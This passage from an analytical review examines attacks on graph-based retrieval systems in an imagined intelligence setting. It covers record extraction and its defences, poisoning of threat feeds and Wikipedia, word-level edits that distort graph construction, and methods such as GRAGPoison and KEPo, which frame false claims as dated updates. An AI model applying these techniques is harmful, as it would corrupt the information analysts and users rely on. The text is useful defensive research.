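The simplest defence is to tell the model to keep the records secret. Liu and colleagues tried five such instructions, which reduced leakage only marginally. Song and colleagues found that an instruction made the model refuse nearly all of the earlier attacks aimed at graphs, but lowered the F1 of their own attack on GPT-4o-mini only from 66.1 to 65.6. A developer who tested the instruction only against known attacks would have wrongly concluded that it worked. Gu and colleagues add that an instruction can have less effect when a lot of retrieved text follows it.

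Another option is to summarise the records before the model answers. In tests by Liu and colleagues, this reduced leakage from queries with no particular target, especially when the summary used new wording. Summarising failed against targeted queries, and sometimes increased the leakage of entities and relations. The summary keeps whatever is most relevant to the question, which for a question about Vey is the secret record.

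Limiting the length of answers has a similar weakness. Gu and colleagues found that halving the limit from 200 to 100 tokens noticeably reduced what their attack recovered from large graphs with well-connected entities. On small graphs, a short answer could still contain most of what there was to find. The lower limit also gave legitimate users worse answers.

### Retrieving less and watching the queries

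A similarity threshold makes the retrieval program discard records that are not close enough to the question, which reduces leakage because the model receives fewer records. But as Liu and colleagues raised the threshold, answers to ordinary medical questions got worse, and at a cosine similarity of 0.8 (where 1 means two vectors point the same way) most queries retrieved almost nothing. The model then answered from its general knowledge, which defeats the purpose of having a graph.

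Song and colleagues set their threshold so that answers lost less than 7% of their usefulness, and the attack's F1 fell from 66.1 to 42.9. Replacing names, email addresses and account names with labels such as "full name" lowered F1 to 40.5 with a similar loss of usefulness, but few intelligence analysts could work with a graph that doesn't name people.

They also tested programs that screen queries before retrieval. A classifier trained on earlier attacks was 100% accurate on validation examples but blocked only 26% of the new attack's queries, leaving the attacker with an F1 of 48.2. With a language model as judge, the attacker's F1 was 51.8. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails blocked 61% of the queries, but the rest still gave the attacker an F1 of 47.1. OpenAI's moderation service, which looks for harmful content in general, blocked none. With limits on the rate and repetition of queries, the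 attacker's F1 was 65.2, because the attack needed at most ten queries per entity.

Screening is likely to be even harder in an intelligence agency, because the text of a query may not show whether a legitimate analyst or a spy wrote it. Both an analyst assigned to the *Sable Tern* and a spy have good reason to ask for everything connected with Vey.

### Altered identifiers and decoys

Song and colleagues propose two defences that confuse an attacker instead of withholding information. The first gives every retrieved record the same identifier. A model listing the records then tends to mix them up, perhaps joining the head of one to the tail of another, but ordinary answers rarely depend on the identifiers. The second adds a pair of false entity names to each record and instructs the model to ignore them in its answers. Attempts to extract the records tend to pick up the false names.

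The table shows how these and several simpler defences affected the attack on the Enron graph. Usefulness, also scored out of 100, is the average overlap between the system's answers and reference answers to 200 ordinary questions.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: attack F1 | Usefulness | Qwen3 30B: attack F1 | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 28.7 | 75.4 | 26.9 |
| Paraphrase the records | 63.8 | 28.6 | 71.6 | 26.0 |
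| Refuse suspected extraction | 60.1 | 27.8 | 70.9 | 27.4 |
| Same identifier for all records | 47.0 | 27.7 | 58.4 | 28.3 |
| Decoys | 14.5 | 27.4 | 27.4 | 28.0 |
| Decoys and same identifier | 16.8 | 27.7 | 15.5 | 27.2 |
| Both, with refusal | 17.9 | 27.7 | 14.8 | 27.4 |

Decoys cost little usefulness and had by far the largest effect. Adding more layers helped with Qwen3 but made matters slightly worse with GPT-4o-mini.

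The 14.8 in the bottom row understates the remaining leak. The attack's precision had dropped to 8.6%, but its recall was still 51.5%, so the attacker obtained more than half of the real relations in a list where about one entry in twelve was true. That list would mislead somebody who believed all of it, but a hostile service could check it against its own records.

How well the defences work also seems to depend on the system. Fu, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Differentially Private GraphRAG* on LightRAG and two other systems, PathRAG and HippoRAG 2, using two sets of documents and the attacks from GraphSteal and the South Korean study. Giving all records the same identifier never lowered the attacks' F1 for relations by as much as five points. Decoys lowered it by less than eight points in eleven of the twelve combinations of system, document set and attack, and by about 14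 in the other. An agency would have to test decoys on its own system before relying on them.

### Putting false relations in the graph

Fu and colleagues propose RelGuard, which alters the source documents before the system builds a graph from them. For each relation, a language model sees only the types of the two entities and suggests ten relations that could hold between them, which may include the original. A person might work for a company, for instance, or have founded it or invested in it. The program then picks one of the ten at random or deletes the relation, favouring replacements close in meaning to the original:

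weight of a replacement = exp(−ε × distance / 2)

Here ε is the privacy budget, and the distance ranges from 0 for the same meaning to 1 for the greatest possible difference. Deletion has a fixed distance, normally 1. In an invented example with only three suggestions, suppose the true relation is "controls" and the suggestions are "controls" at distance 0, "advises" at 0.4 and "has sued" at 0.6. With ε set to 5, their weights are 1, 0.37 and 0.22, and deletion has a weight of 0.08. Dividing each weight by the sum of all four gives a 60% chance that the sentence about Vey and Larkmoor will keep "controls", a 22% chance that it will use "advises", a 13% chance that it will use "has sued", and a 5% chance that it will be deleted.

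At this budget, RelGuard lowered the F1 for relations by 31 to 49 points in tests with GPT-4o-mini. Scores for answering ordinary questions fell by 3 to 9 points. RelGuard did much less to hide which entities were connected. On LightRAG, one attack's F1 for connections alone fell only from 89.6 to 83.3. The mathematical guarantee limits what an attacker can learn about the type of relation between two entities, but does not cover whether the original documents connected them.

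These are serious faults for an intelligence agency. Reading that he advises Larkmoor would alarm Vey nearly as much as reading that he controls it, because either answer shows that the agency has connected them. The agency's analysts would also be working from a graph in which many relations were deliberately false.

*Making Theft Useless* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes AURA, a scheme that adds plausible false entries to a graph to make stolen copies unreliable. Entries carry encrypted tags, which let a system with the secret key remove the false ones before the language model sees them. In tests, systems running on a stolen copy without the key answered only about 5% of questions correctly, while the owner's answers did not change. But AURA protects only against theft of the graph itself, because the owner's live system removes the false entries before answering anyone who questions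 it.

### Checking clearance before retrieval

Most of these defences leave the secret in the text that the model receives and try to keep it out of the answer. Filtering by clearance keeps records the user may not see out of that text, so no wording of the question can make the model repeat them. The retrieval program looks up which records the user may see and searches only those. If the inspector is not cleared for the dock worker's report, the model receives the records about the ship's owner and port calls but not the one about Vey.

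An instruction to keep a secret works only if the model follows it for every possible question, including those nobody tested. A permission check compares the user's clearance with the record's label, so the wording of the request doesn't affect the result. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the field, likewise notes that permission rules can hardly constrain a model once it has the retrieved text.

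Fixed checks have also done better than filters that use a model to decide what a user may see. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which row-level database permissions reduced leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. It also cites a learned confidentiality filter that caught only 74% of cases when users left out the name of the project. *ARBITER* (2025), which adds AI-driven filters to ordinary role-based permissions, enforced access correctly 85% of the time. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works on the language model's internal signals and reduced permission violations by up to 86.5%. Such filters may be useful as a second barrier, but one that is wrong about one time in seven, as ARBITER was, is a poor way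 to protect an informant.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three ways to arrange the checks:

- The system can store an access label with each item and filter during the search. This is adequate if the labels are reliable, but a change of policy may mean relabelling a great many items.
- It can keep the most sensitive material in a physically separate store. This gives strong protection at the price of duplicated data, and makes it hard to combine results from different stores.
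- It can search everything and drop the forbidden items before the model sees them. This is the easiest to build and insufficient alone, because one failure of the filter exposes whatever the search returned.

Graphs are harder to protect because retrieval often has two stages. A search first finds relevant documents or entities, and the program then follows edges from them. If the program checks permissions only during the search, the search may correctly return a public register entry for Larkmoor, and the program may then follow an edge to Vey without checking whether the inspector is allowed to see it. *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) shows that two retrieval components that are each secure can still leak data when combined, unless the system checks authorisation again when it passes results from one to the other. The safest rule is to check permissions on every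 edge before following it.

The descriptions need labels too. If a language model wrote Larkmoor's description from a public register and the dock worker's report, the description may contain the secret even if the register entry does not. The agency could give each description the highest classification of any report behind it, or write a separate one for each level of clearance. Summaries of whole groups of entities need the same treatment, as do the stored vectors, which an attacker may be able to turn back into text. All of this requires accurate provenance. If somebody labels the dock worker's report as unclassified, the check will release it even when working correctly.

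### What a clearance check cannot stop

A clearance check does not stop a user who is entitled to the secret. Song and colleagues assume their attacker is a legitimate user, a malicious insider or somebody with an insider's stolen password, and all three pass the check. The agency can limit the loss by giving each account access to fewer records. But the case against Vey depends on three edges, and an analyst who may see only two of them cannot make that case. A false report that the agency has accepted as genuine will also pass the check if its label matches the user's clearance.

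The system's replies can reveal information even when it withholds the records. If it tells the inspector that he is not cleared to know who controls Larkmoor, he learns that the agency has an answer. The reply should be the same as it would be if no such record existed. Totals need the same care, because a system that reports how many companies Vey controls but names only those the user may see reveals that there are others.

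Finally, a user may infer the secret from facts he is permitted to see. Bouguerra and colleagues showed how this can work in tests that used the rest of a graph to restore deleted links. The inspector might be allowed to see that Vey and Larkmoor share a lawyer, and that the agency asked the port to record every night call by the *Sable Tern* two days after it opened a file on Vey. From these facts he could guess the secret. A check applied to one record at a time will let him see them all, because none of the records is secret by itself.

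## False reports in the sources that feed a graph

A clearance check limits who can read a graph but does not keep false facts out, and Vey can write to many of the sources that the agency's programs collect from. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), Hershkovitz (2026) contrasts poisoning with two older methods, conventional cyber operations, which usually require access to a protected system, and propaganda, which requires an audience. Poisoning can work without either because the victim's own programs fetch the data and analysts may see only an answer based on it.

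Cyber-defence teams have good reason to read sources that anyone can write to. Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025), in *False Alarms, Real Damage*, cite a finding that posts about vulnerabilities appeared on Twitter up to 148 days before the US National Vulnerability Database disclosed them. A team could follow only a fixed list of trusted sources, but Shafee and colleagues note that such lists are hard to keep up to date and that an attacker can take over a trusted source.

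Organisations use shared threat feeds to tell each other about attacks on their networks. Dunnett, Pal and Jadidi (2022), in *Challenges and Opportunities of Blockchain for Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing*, explain that contributors want to be anonymous, because admitting to a break-in can drive away customers, but readers want to know who is vouching for the information. A platform that hides its contributors' names will struggle to hold anyone responsible for a false report. An agency has much the same problem with an allied service that won't identify its informants.

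### From a news site to a stored triple

Suppose Vey wants the agency to stop connecting him with the *Sable Tern*. He pays a little-known shipping news site to report that Larkmoor has a new owner, a retired shipbroker named Ilse Brandt. The article then goes through the same steps as the dock worker's report:

1. A program that searches the web for companies already in the graph finds the article and saves it with its address and date.
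2. A classifier checks whether the article is relevant. It is, because it concerns a company that the agency is following.
3. A language model extracts the candidate triple (Ilse Brandt, controls, Larkmoor Trading).
4. Entity resolution matches "Larkmoor" to the existing company, which is easy because the name is unusual, and creates a new node for Brandt.
5. The triple has a valid form, so the system stores it with its provenance.

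The provenance is accurate, since the site did publish the article on that date, but the claim is false. If five other sites copy the article, the graph may list six sources for the sale, all of which depend on one payment from Vey, while the true triple has only the dock worker as a source.

The graph now lists two owners for Larkmoor. If the system keeps only the more recent one, a search for ports that Vey's companies' ships have visited will no longer return Port Osk. Even if it keeps both, the doubt might delay an inspection until the cargo has gone.

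New subjects are particularly easy to poison. Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) point out in *AuthRank* that there may be little genuine information about an emerging threat, so a search is more likely to retrieve whatever an attacker has planted. In one test, planted documents described Scattered Spider, a criminal hacking group, as a team that companies hire to test their own security. A question about the group's purpose retrieved only planted documents. The system declined to answer, but it was using a defence that scores the credibility of sources. Jia and colleagues consider the danger greater for AI agents that search in several steps, because a false document found early can influence what the agent looks for next.

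### Fake threat reports written by GPT-2

In the best-known experiment on false threat reports, described in *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (2021), Ranade, Piplai and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2 on 1,000 security news articles, 16,000 CVE records and 500 technical reports about hacking groups. They then gave it the first sentence of a genuine text and let it write the rest. The model produced plausible text, much of it wrong in ways the researchers had not chosen. For example, it described APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored group, as based in Moscow.

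Ten cybersecurity professionals, with 15 years of experience on average, each judged 28 genuine and 28 generated texts. The table shows their combined answers.

| | Judged true | Judged fake |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine texts | 206 | 74 |
| Generated texts | 220 | 60 |

The professionals were right 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. (The paper also gives a figure of 36.8%, which does not match these counts.) They accepted 79% of the generated texts and 74% of the genuine ones. Most of the generated texts mentioned products alongside unrelated attack methods, but the professionals usually accepted them if the sentences were fluent. The fakes they caught contained more language errors.

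The experiment is weaker evidence of how analysts would perform at work. The professionals judged 76% of all the texts to be true, so a general readiness to believe what they read explains part of the result. They also weren't allowed to use a search engine, which would have quickly shown that APT41 is Chinese. Still, experienced readers could not rely on the writing alone to spot a fake. An automated pipeline might do no better, and there may be nobody checking its sources.

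Ranade and colleagues then put one generated sentence through a program that builds a cyber-threat graph. The sentence was about the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers hid malicious code in a widely used network-management product. The program extracted phrases from it, classified them as attack methods and produced two false triples:

- (SolarWinds hack, uses, clicks an icon)
- (SolarWinds hack, uses, connect the service)

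With these in the graph, a search for campaigns in which somebody clicks an icon returned the SolarWinds hack. A search for the methods used in the hack returned four, two of which were false. Security staff use such results to write detection rules, so false methods could lead to false alarms.

This is a single example, so it does not show how often a false report would get through. The two triples are also too garbled to mislead a careful analyst for long. A clean triple placing APT41 in Moscow would do more damage, because defenders might prepare for the wrong group. Ranade and colleagues did not test what the text making that claim would add to the graph. They also left more targeted attacks, with false details chosen by the attacker, for later work. An attacker can also make small edits to a genuine report to corrupt the triples that a program extracts from it.

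### Tests with newer models

Language models have improved greatly since GPT-2, but research on fake threat reports has moved more slowly. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, a survey published in July 2026, still cites the study of ten professionals. It warns that a poisoned knowledge graph can amplify errors because language models rely on the graph to keep their answers accurate.

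In *What if, Behind the Curtain, There Is Only an LLM?*, Pietrzak, Mączka and Niemiec (2025) carried out a similar experiment with TinyLlama, which is small enough to fine-tune on a personal computer with one graphics card. Cybersecurity professionals distinguished its reports from genuine ones with an accuracy of about 50%. According to a summary by Jia and colleagues, Huang and colleagues also concluded in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected* that people could not tell the difference, whatever their background. An attacker therefore needs neither a leading model nor much money to write a convincing fake. A leading model would probably make fewer of the language errors that gave away some of GPT-2's texts and keep a chosen falsehood more consistent throughout a long report.

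Pietrzak and colleagues also trained a detector, which was 98.5% accurate on their test set and 88.5% accurate on unseen data. The second figure is closer to what a user could expect. If fakes were rare, most of the reports it flagged would be genuine. With 10 fakes among 1,000 reports, and an error rate of 11.5% for both fake and genuine reports, it would catch about nine fakes and flag about 114 genuine reports. The detector also learned to recognise text written by a model, rather than false claims, so it might reject an accurate report that a security company had drafted with a language model and accept a false one that Vey had typed himself.

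Programs that select relevant text are easy to fool too. Shafee and colleagues used chatbots to write text that resembled cybersecurity news, then tested how much of it classifiers would wrongly accept as security-related. A specialised classifier accepted up to 97%, and ChatGPT-4o up to 75%. One example is a notice about an imaginary software upgrade that contains a number resembling a CVE identifier and the abbreviation RCE, which normally refers to a serious type of flaw. A classifier that relies on such surface features will mistake the notice for a security warning.

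These failures let irrelevant material into the pipeline, but even a perfect relevance filter would not stop a lie about a relevant subject. The agency's filter should select the article about Larkmoor's new owner, but someone still has to check whether the sale took place.

### VirusTotal and flooded feeds

In the VirusTotal incident, which the NIST taxonomy also mentions, somebody changed how security companies classified files without breaking into their systems. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, reports that researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one type of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Many samples had arrived on the sharing platform within a short time. Their code was between 74% and 98% similar, and all had the same compile time, which is when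 source code is converted into a runnable file. The researchers discovered that somebody had used a tool to make many altered versions of one original.

*added VirusTotal case-study*, an early entry for a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, records that several security companies began to classify the altered files as the ransomware, although most of the files would not run. It concludes that the files had poisoned the data that machine-learning models use to recognise this ransomware. Neither account names the person responsible or establishes a motive. Ranade and colleagues describe the attack as a McAfee demonstration, but AVID's account shows that McAfee discovered it.

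A cyber-threat graph that imported wrong labels would gain a false triple for each mislabeled file, even if the file does not run. An analyst counting those triples would see a surge in ransomware that had not happened. Agreement among several companies might look like independent confirmation, even if they had all learned from the same uploads.

Flooding a platform with false reports can work even if nobody believes them. Dunnett and colleagues call this "denial of intelligence", by analogy with attacks that overwhelm a website with requests. Suppose an attacker breaks into one company and plans to use the same method against others. The first victim shares a warning, and the attacker hides it among invented reports. A team that can read 100 reports a day will see the warning if only the usual 100 arrive. If the attacker adds 900 similar reports and the team picks 100 at random, its chance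 of seeing the warning that day falls to 10%.

The volume of genuine material makes false reports easier to plant. Dunnett and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 250 million technical indicators, such as suspicious network addresses, are shared every day. Nobody can read these one by one, so many organisations import them automatically. Some shared reports include detection rules that a recipient's monitoring software can load directly. A false rule could make the software treat normal activity as an attack, and the resulting alarms could conceal a real attack.

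Dunnett and colleagues present both attacks as theoretical. Shafee and colleagues describe a milder version that does happen. People on web forums claim to have stolen a company's data, but the data turn out to be invented or copied from an old leak. News sites and threat feeds sometimes repeat these claims before anyone verifies them, and defenders waste time responding. A false claim can reach a graph this way even if the person making it only wants money.

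### The Pravda network and Wikipedia

States also put false material into public sources on a large scale. The Russia-linked Pravda network runs more than 180 fake news sites. Hershkovitz's account draws on investigations by Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, and by the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Investigators found over 1,900 links to the network in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, including 922 in the Russian edition and 580 in the Ukrainian. Most were in articles related to the war between the two countries.

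According to Hershkovitz, the campaign also changed what articles said. Some edits described the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as an internal conflict or exaggerated Ukrainian casualties. Others quoted invented experts or added defamatory claims to the biographies of Ukrainian and Western officials. Anyone can check such edits in Wikipedia's public page histories. The number of links measures harm less directly, because it does not show how many links supported a false statement, how long they remained or how many people read them.

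The evidence about chatbots is weaker. Hershkovitz writes that the network "successfully poisons AI training data" used by systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, and that none gave a warning when asked about content related to the network. The missing warnings show that the chatbots failed to identify an unreliable source, but not that the models learned anything from it in training, because a chatbot with web search could have found the same pages when somebody asked. Testing the chatbots with search switched off would help separate the two explanations, though a model could also have learned the same claims elsewhere. The memorandum reports no measurement of what the models learned from the network. An agency would need to know this because it could block the network's sites from its own retrieval program but could not simply delete claims that a model had learned.

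Hershkovitz also describes research from 2023 in which Google DeepMind and the Swiss university ETH Zürich examined how false edits could enter training data. AI developers often use snapshots, copies of Wikipedia made at predictable times. If somebody makes a false edit just before a snapshot, the copy keeps it even if a volunteer corrects the live article soon afterwards. The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison at least 6.5% of the documents in English Wikipedia this way. They also calculated that an attacker could poison 0.01% of some web-based data sets by spending about $60 on lapsed domains. The memorandum lists this work among real-world cases, but the researchers showed only what an attacker could do. A knowledge graph built from an old snapshot will likewise keep errors that Wikipedia has since corrected.

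People and machines may also rely on the same poisoned source. An analyst who doubts a chatbot's answer may look the subject up in Wikipedia, and if the chatbot's answer came from there, the article will appear to confirm it. An analyst checking whether Brandt bought Larkmoor would find six news sites reporting the purchase. A source that Vey could not influence, such as a bank's record of the payment, would provide a better check.

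### Evidence of effects on intelligence work

Hershkovitz argues that an adversary could influence a classified model without breaching a classified network, because defence and intelligence agencies frequently fine-tune public models. This is plausible, but Hershkovitz infers it from how agencies build their systems. The memorandum does not trace a false claim from a Pravda site to an intelligence assessment, or show that such a claim changed a decision.

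There is little direct evidence, and none of the four main cases involves an intelligence or police database. In 2016, Twitter users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to post racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within a day. The other cases are the Pravda network and two research demonstrations, one involving Wikipedia and web data sets and the other a laboratory attack on a model that predicts warfarin doses. The VirusTotal incident is closer, since somebody changed data that security companies relied on, which changed their classifications. But VirusTotal is a sharing platform that accepts files from outsiders, so the incident is weak evidence about a closed system.

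Attacks may be more common than the few confirmed cases suggest. Shafee and colleagues note that organisations seldom disclose a confirmed poisoning of a threat-intelligence platform. An intelligence agency has even more reason to keep quiet, because disclosure would reveal to the adversary which lie had worked and how long it had lasted.

The agency might also fail to recognise an attack. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) found that models make mistakes even with genuine reports. A report about one hacking group often mentions other groups that have used the same method, and the model can confuse them. If the graph credits a method to the wrong group, the cause could be a planted report or an ordinary extraction error. To find out, someone has to check the original text, which is possible only if the system has kept it.

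An organisation that used only internal sources would still face this threat. Ranade and colleagues expect that an attack on an organisation's private data would most likely come from an employee. Hershkovitz compares this with classical espionage, since a foreign intelligence service could recruit someone in a research laboratory or at a contractor to insert false data. The insider would already have permission to edit the data, and the tampering could be very hard to trace.

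Suspicion can also do damage. Hershkovitz warns that leaders who suspect poisoning may decide more slowly, overrule their systems or stop using them. An adversary could therefore benefit even from a fake that the agency discovers. If analysts learned that Vey had invented Larkmoor's sale, they might reasonably wonder whether the dock worker's true report was also fake.

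## How small changes of text corrupt graph construction

An adversary can corrupt a graph by editing a few words in a document the agency already trusts, without planting a false report. In most Graph RAG systems, a language model builds the graph from ordinary text, and the result depends on small details of wording, such as whether a sentence names a man or calls him "he". A small edit can therefore change which facts the model extracts and whom it attaches them to.

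### From passages to summaries

Microsoft's GraphRAG first cuts each document into short passages, called chunks. A language model lists and describes the entities and relations in each chunk. The program then merges records that seem to concern the same entity and combines their descriptions. It divides the merged graph into communities, which are groups of entities with many links among themselves, and a language model summarizes each community.

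An error in one step affects every later one. If the dock worker's report is split into two chunks, Vey's name may appear only in the first, and the statement that "he" paid for the cargo only in the second. A model that processes the second chunk alone cannot identify who paid, so it may leave out the payment or create a new entity called "the buyer".

The system answers questions by local or global search. Local search starts from the entities most similar to the question, as in the harbour inspector's case, and also collects the summaries of their communities. It ranks relations between two selected entities first, and among those it gives priority to entities with many links. Global search, which suits broad questions, relies on the community summaries.

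### Two people in one node, or one person in two

An analyst asks which ports the ships of Anton Vey's companies have visited. The answer depends on all three edges of the example graph.

In a missed merge, the system creates separate nodes for "Anton Vey" and the "A. Vey" in the dock worker's report. The link to Larkmoor is attached to the "A. Vey" node, so a search that starts from the businessman's node never reaches the ship. The communities may change too. "A. Vey" would join a community with Larkmoor and the port, while Anton Vey would stay with his hotels and charities in a community whose summary contains nothing about arms.

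A wrong merge puts Anton Vey, the businessman, and Anna Vey, the customs clerk, in one node. If Anna controls her family's ferry firm, whose boats call at three nearby ports, the analyst's answer will list four ports, three of which have nothing to do with Anton. The ferry firm may also come under suspicion.

One such mistake can create or destroy many paths in the graph. If the businessman has six neighbours and the clerk has four others, merging them creates 6 × 4 = 24 false two-step paths between his neighbours and hers. Splitting a person with ten neighbours into nodes with six and four destroys 24 true ones. An analyst might notice a wrong merge, since few businessmen also work shifts in a customs office. A wrong split is harder to spot because it only removes results from a query.

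### Rewriting passages around a central entity

The clearest evidence that small edits matter comes from Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*. Their attacker adds no documents and changes only existing text. The targeted version of the attack tries to change the answer to one question. It looks for a community in which the entity the question is about is central and the summary is short:

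score = (1 + degree) × (1 + betweenness) / log(1 + length of summary)

Degree measures the share of other entities that an entity links to, and betweenness measures how often it lies on the shortest path between two others. In the four-entity example, Larkmoor links to two of the three other entities and lies on the shortest path for two of the three pairs. Both values are 0.67, so the numerator is about 2.8. Vey has one link and is not on the shortest path between any two others, which gives a numerator of about 1.3. A question about Larkmoor would therefore be easier to manipulate than one about Vey. A defender could use the same score to decide which passages a person should check.

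The attack then finds the passages that mention the entity and its neighbours, and ranks them by their importance in the graph, their relevance to the question and their emotional tone. A language model rewrites the top few. The average success rate was 55.8% with one rewritten passage and 91.2% with three, and rewriting more passages hardly helped.

Wen and colleagues tested this on *The Little Prince* and two long Wikipedia articles about financial crises. The attack succeeded for 93.1% of questions about the novella and about 90% of those about the articles. The researchers emphasise that changing only 48 of 94,496 words was enough, but 48 was the smallest edit to the novella and the average was 155. The 94,496 figure is probably a count of characters, because the novella has only about 17,000 words in English. If so, the average edit changed about 0.9% of the words, which is still small.

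The attacker is also assumed to have no access to the graph, but the method ranks the graph's communities. So in practice the attacker would have to build a surrogate graph from the same text, which is easy for a single Wikipedia article and much harder for an agency's archive.

### Breaking the references between mentions

In the untargeted version, the attacker tries to damage as many answers as possible and knows only that the system builds a graph from text. The attacker weakens the words that tie mentions together, for instance by replacing a pronoun with a vaguer phrase or altering the form of a name. Each sentence still makes sense, but the program no longer links the sentences that concern the same person, which produces missed merges. Wen and colleagues did not test edits designed to cause wrong merges.

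With 60 words changed in Wikipedia's article on the Russo-Ukrainian War, accuracy on questions fell from 95% to 50% in Microsoft's system. In LightRAG it fell from 90% to 45%. Replacing words with synonyms, without regard to references, lowered accuracy only to 85% in both. (The article's stated length of 134,072 words may be another count of characters.)

The graph itself seemed to change even more. In Microsoft's system, only 28% of the original edges remained after 60 words were changed, a loss of about 270 edges. Much of this loss may be unrelated to the attack, because a language model can word its entities and relations differently each time it reads the same text. Wen and colleagues do not report how much two graphs built from the unedited article would differ. The fall in accuracy is better evidence of the attack's effect, because accuracy fell much less in the synonym test, where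 the graph was rebuilt after ordinary edits.

Xiao, Chen and colleagues, in *LogicPoison*, also describe an attack that corrupts a graph's logical connections instead of inserting false content.

Wen and colleagues tested three defences, and all did badly. A filter that looks for improbable wording had an F1 score of 0.07 against the targeted attack and 0.04 against the untargeted one. A language model asked to spot poisoned passages scored 0.13 and 0.11. The third defence, which compared each passage's meaning before and after the untargeted edits, scored 0.07. But anyone who has the original text can find every edit with an ordinary file comparison, so these results apply mainly to documents that an attacker changed before the agency first collected them.

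The tests were also small. Each document had 20 to 30 questions, so one answer could change a result by three to five percentage points, and the graphs contained between about 100 and 440 entities. Each graph came from a single document, whereas an agency may have several reports of the same fact, and editing one leaves the others intact. Having several reports helps least with the most important secrets. Only the dock worker reported Vey's link to Larkmoor, so no other report would contradict a change to that one.

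### Why planted answers do worse against a graph

PoisonedRAG, the best-known attack on plain document retrieval, plants passages that repeat an expected question and then answer it falsely. In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it on about 300 questions in each of four subjects. The table shows how often it caused a wrong answer.

| Subject | Plain retrieval | GraphRAG | LightRAG |
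|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 88.4% | 57.6% | 59.6% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 61.9% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 56.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 63.2% |

Turning text into a graph removes some of the poisoned content. The extraction model may leave out a false claim, and if it processes true and false accounts together, it tends to produce an accurate description. A planted entity also has few links, so its relations rank low.

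Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) note in *KEPo* that a question states no fact, so it produces no complete triple. A false answer often ends up in a small community cut off from the rest of the graph. Hidden commands such as "ignore previous instructions" usually name no entity or relation, so they do not enter the graph.

### One false relation for several questions

Liang and colleagues designed an attack called GRAGPoison, which exploits relations in the graph that several questions depend on. For example, "How can we detect the Stuxnet malware?" and "How can we mitigate it?" both depend on the technique that Stuxnet uses, so one false triple about that technique can spoil both answers.

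The attacker does not see the graph, so a language model breaks the target questions into steps and guesses which relations they share. The program then repeatedly picks the relation that covers the most remaining questions. For each relation picked, the attacker writes a competing relation and a story in which the true fact held until a certain date and then something changed. Vey's article about the sale of Larkmoor to Ilse Brandt has the same form. Further planted sentences link the false entity to others, which raises its rank.

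The attack on GraphRAG, with GPT-4o writing the text, succeeded on 89.2% of general questions, 76.1% of those on geography, 75.8% of those on medicine and 96.4% of those on cybersecurity. Each false relation affected 2.3 to 3.4 questions on average. These figures count any wrong answer as a success, including mistakes the system might have made anyway. However, the rates were almost as high, from 73.8% to 95.0%, when the attacker had to produce a particular wrong answer.

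Adding three supporting relations raised the attack's success rate by 40 to 60 percentage points. Removing the later date from the story lowered the rate by 18.3 points on average, more than removing any other part. Liang and colleagues' explanation is that a date after the end of the model's training makes the model less likely to rely on what it learned in training.

Most of the defences they tested had little effect:

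- Rewording the users' questions lowered success by at most 2.9 points, because the reworded questions still depend on the same relation.
- Letting the model use its own knowledge lowered it by at most 5.8 points. It would probably help even less with Larkmoor, about which a public model knows nothing.
- Comparing three answers to the same question stopped roughly 10% of attacks in geography and medicine, and none in cybersecurity.
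- A filter for improbable wording did little better than chance on text written by GPT-4o. To catch 80% of the text written by a smaller model, it had to flag 60% of the genuine text.

Labelling each passage with the trustworthiness of its source worked much better, lowering the attack's success rate on general questions from 89.2% to 45.7%. But Liang and colleagues gave planted passages three points out of five and genuine ones five, so the labels were always right. An agency could not label passages that reliably, and passages an attacker edited in a trusted source would receive the higher score.

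### A falsehood presented as an update

KEPo, an attack by Chen and colleagues, also presents a false claim as new information, but invents more of the history behind it. The planted text starts with an earlier stage of knowledge, then gives the true fact, explains why people now doubt it, and ends with the false claim as the latest finding. In one example, the text uses an invented 2024 report to replace the usual methods of diagnosing rectal cancer. The true fact connects the planted text to the existing graph, and the dates make the model more likely to select the false claim.

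Chen and colleagues explain the effect using conditional perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text Y is to a language model that already has the facts X:

perplexity = p(Y | X)^(−1/number of tokens in Y)

A ten-token false claim with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ has a perplexity of 100. If a ten-token history is added that makes the claim seem almost inevitable, and the whole text has a probability of 10⁻²⁴, perplexity falls to about 16. This drop is only partial evidence that the history makes the claim more believable, because perplexity is averaged over tokens and adding any predictable words can lower it.

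A direct test gives stronger evidence for the method. On questions about stories, KEPo succeeded 63.3% of the time in LightRAG's local search, but only 36.6% of the time without the invented links between the earlier, true accounts and the false ones. The planted text rarely has to rank first in the search results. On medical questions, it ranked first about 5% of the time in local search but was in the top ten 69% of the time. It can then reach the model together with the truth, which the planted text describes as out of date.

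Three defences each lowered KEPo's success by less than one point: rewording questions, telling the model to ignore planted instructions, and scanning the text for suspicious commands. The last two predictably failed because they target instructions, and KEPo's text contains none.

### Whether graphs are safer

Chen and colleagues also ran four attacks against plain retrieval and several graph systems, including a simplified version of GraphRAG. The table gives the share of questions for which each attack produced the chosen false answer, averaged over stories, medicine and general knowledge. CorruptRAG is a later refinement of PoisonedRAG.

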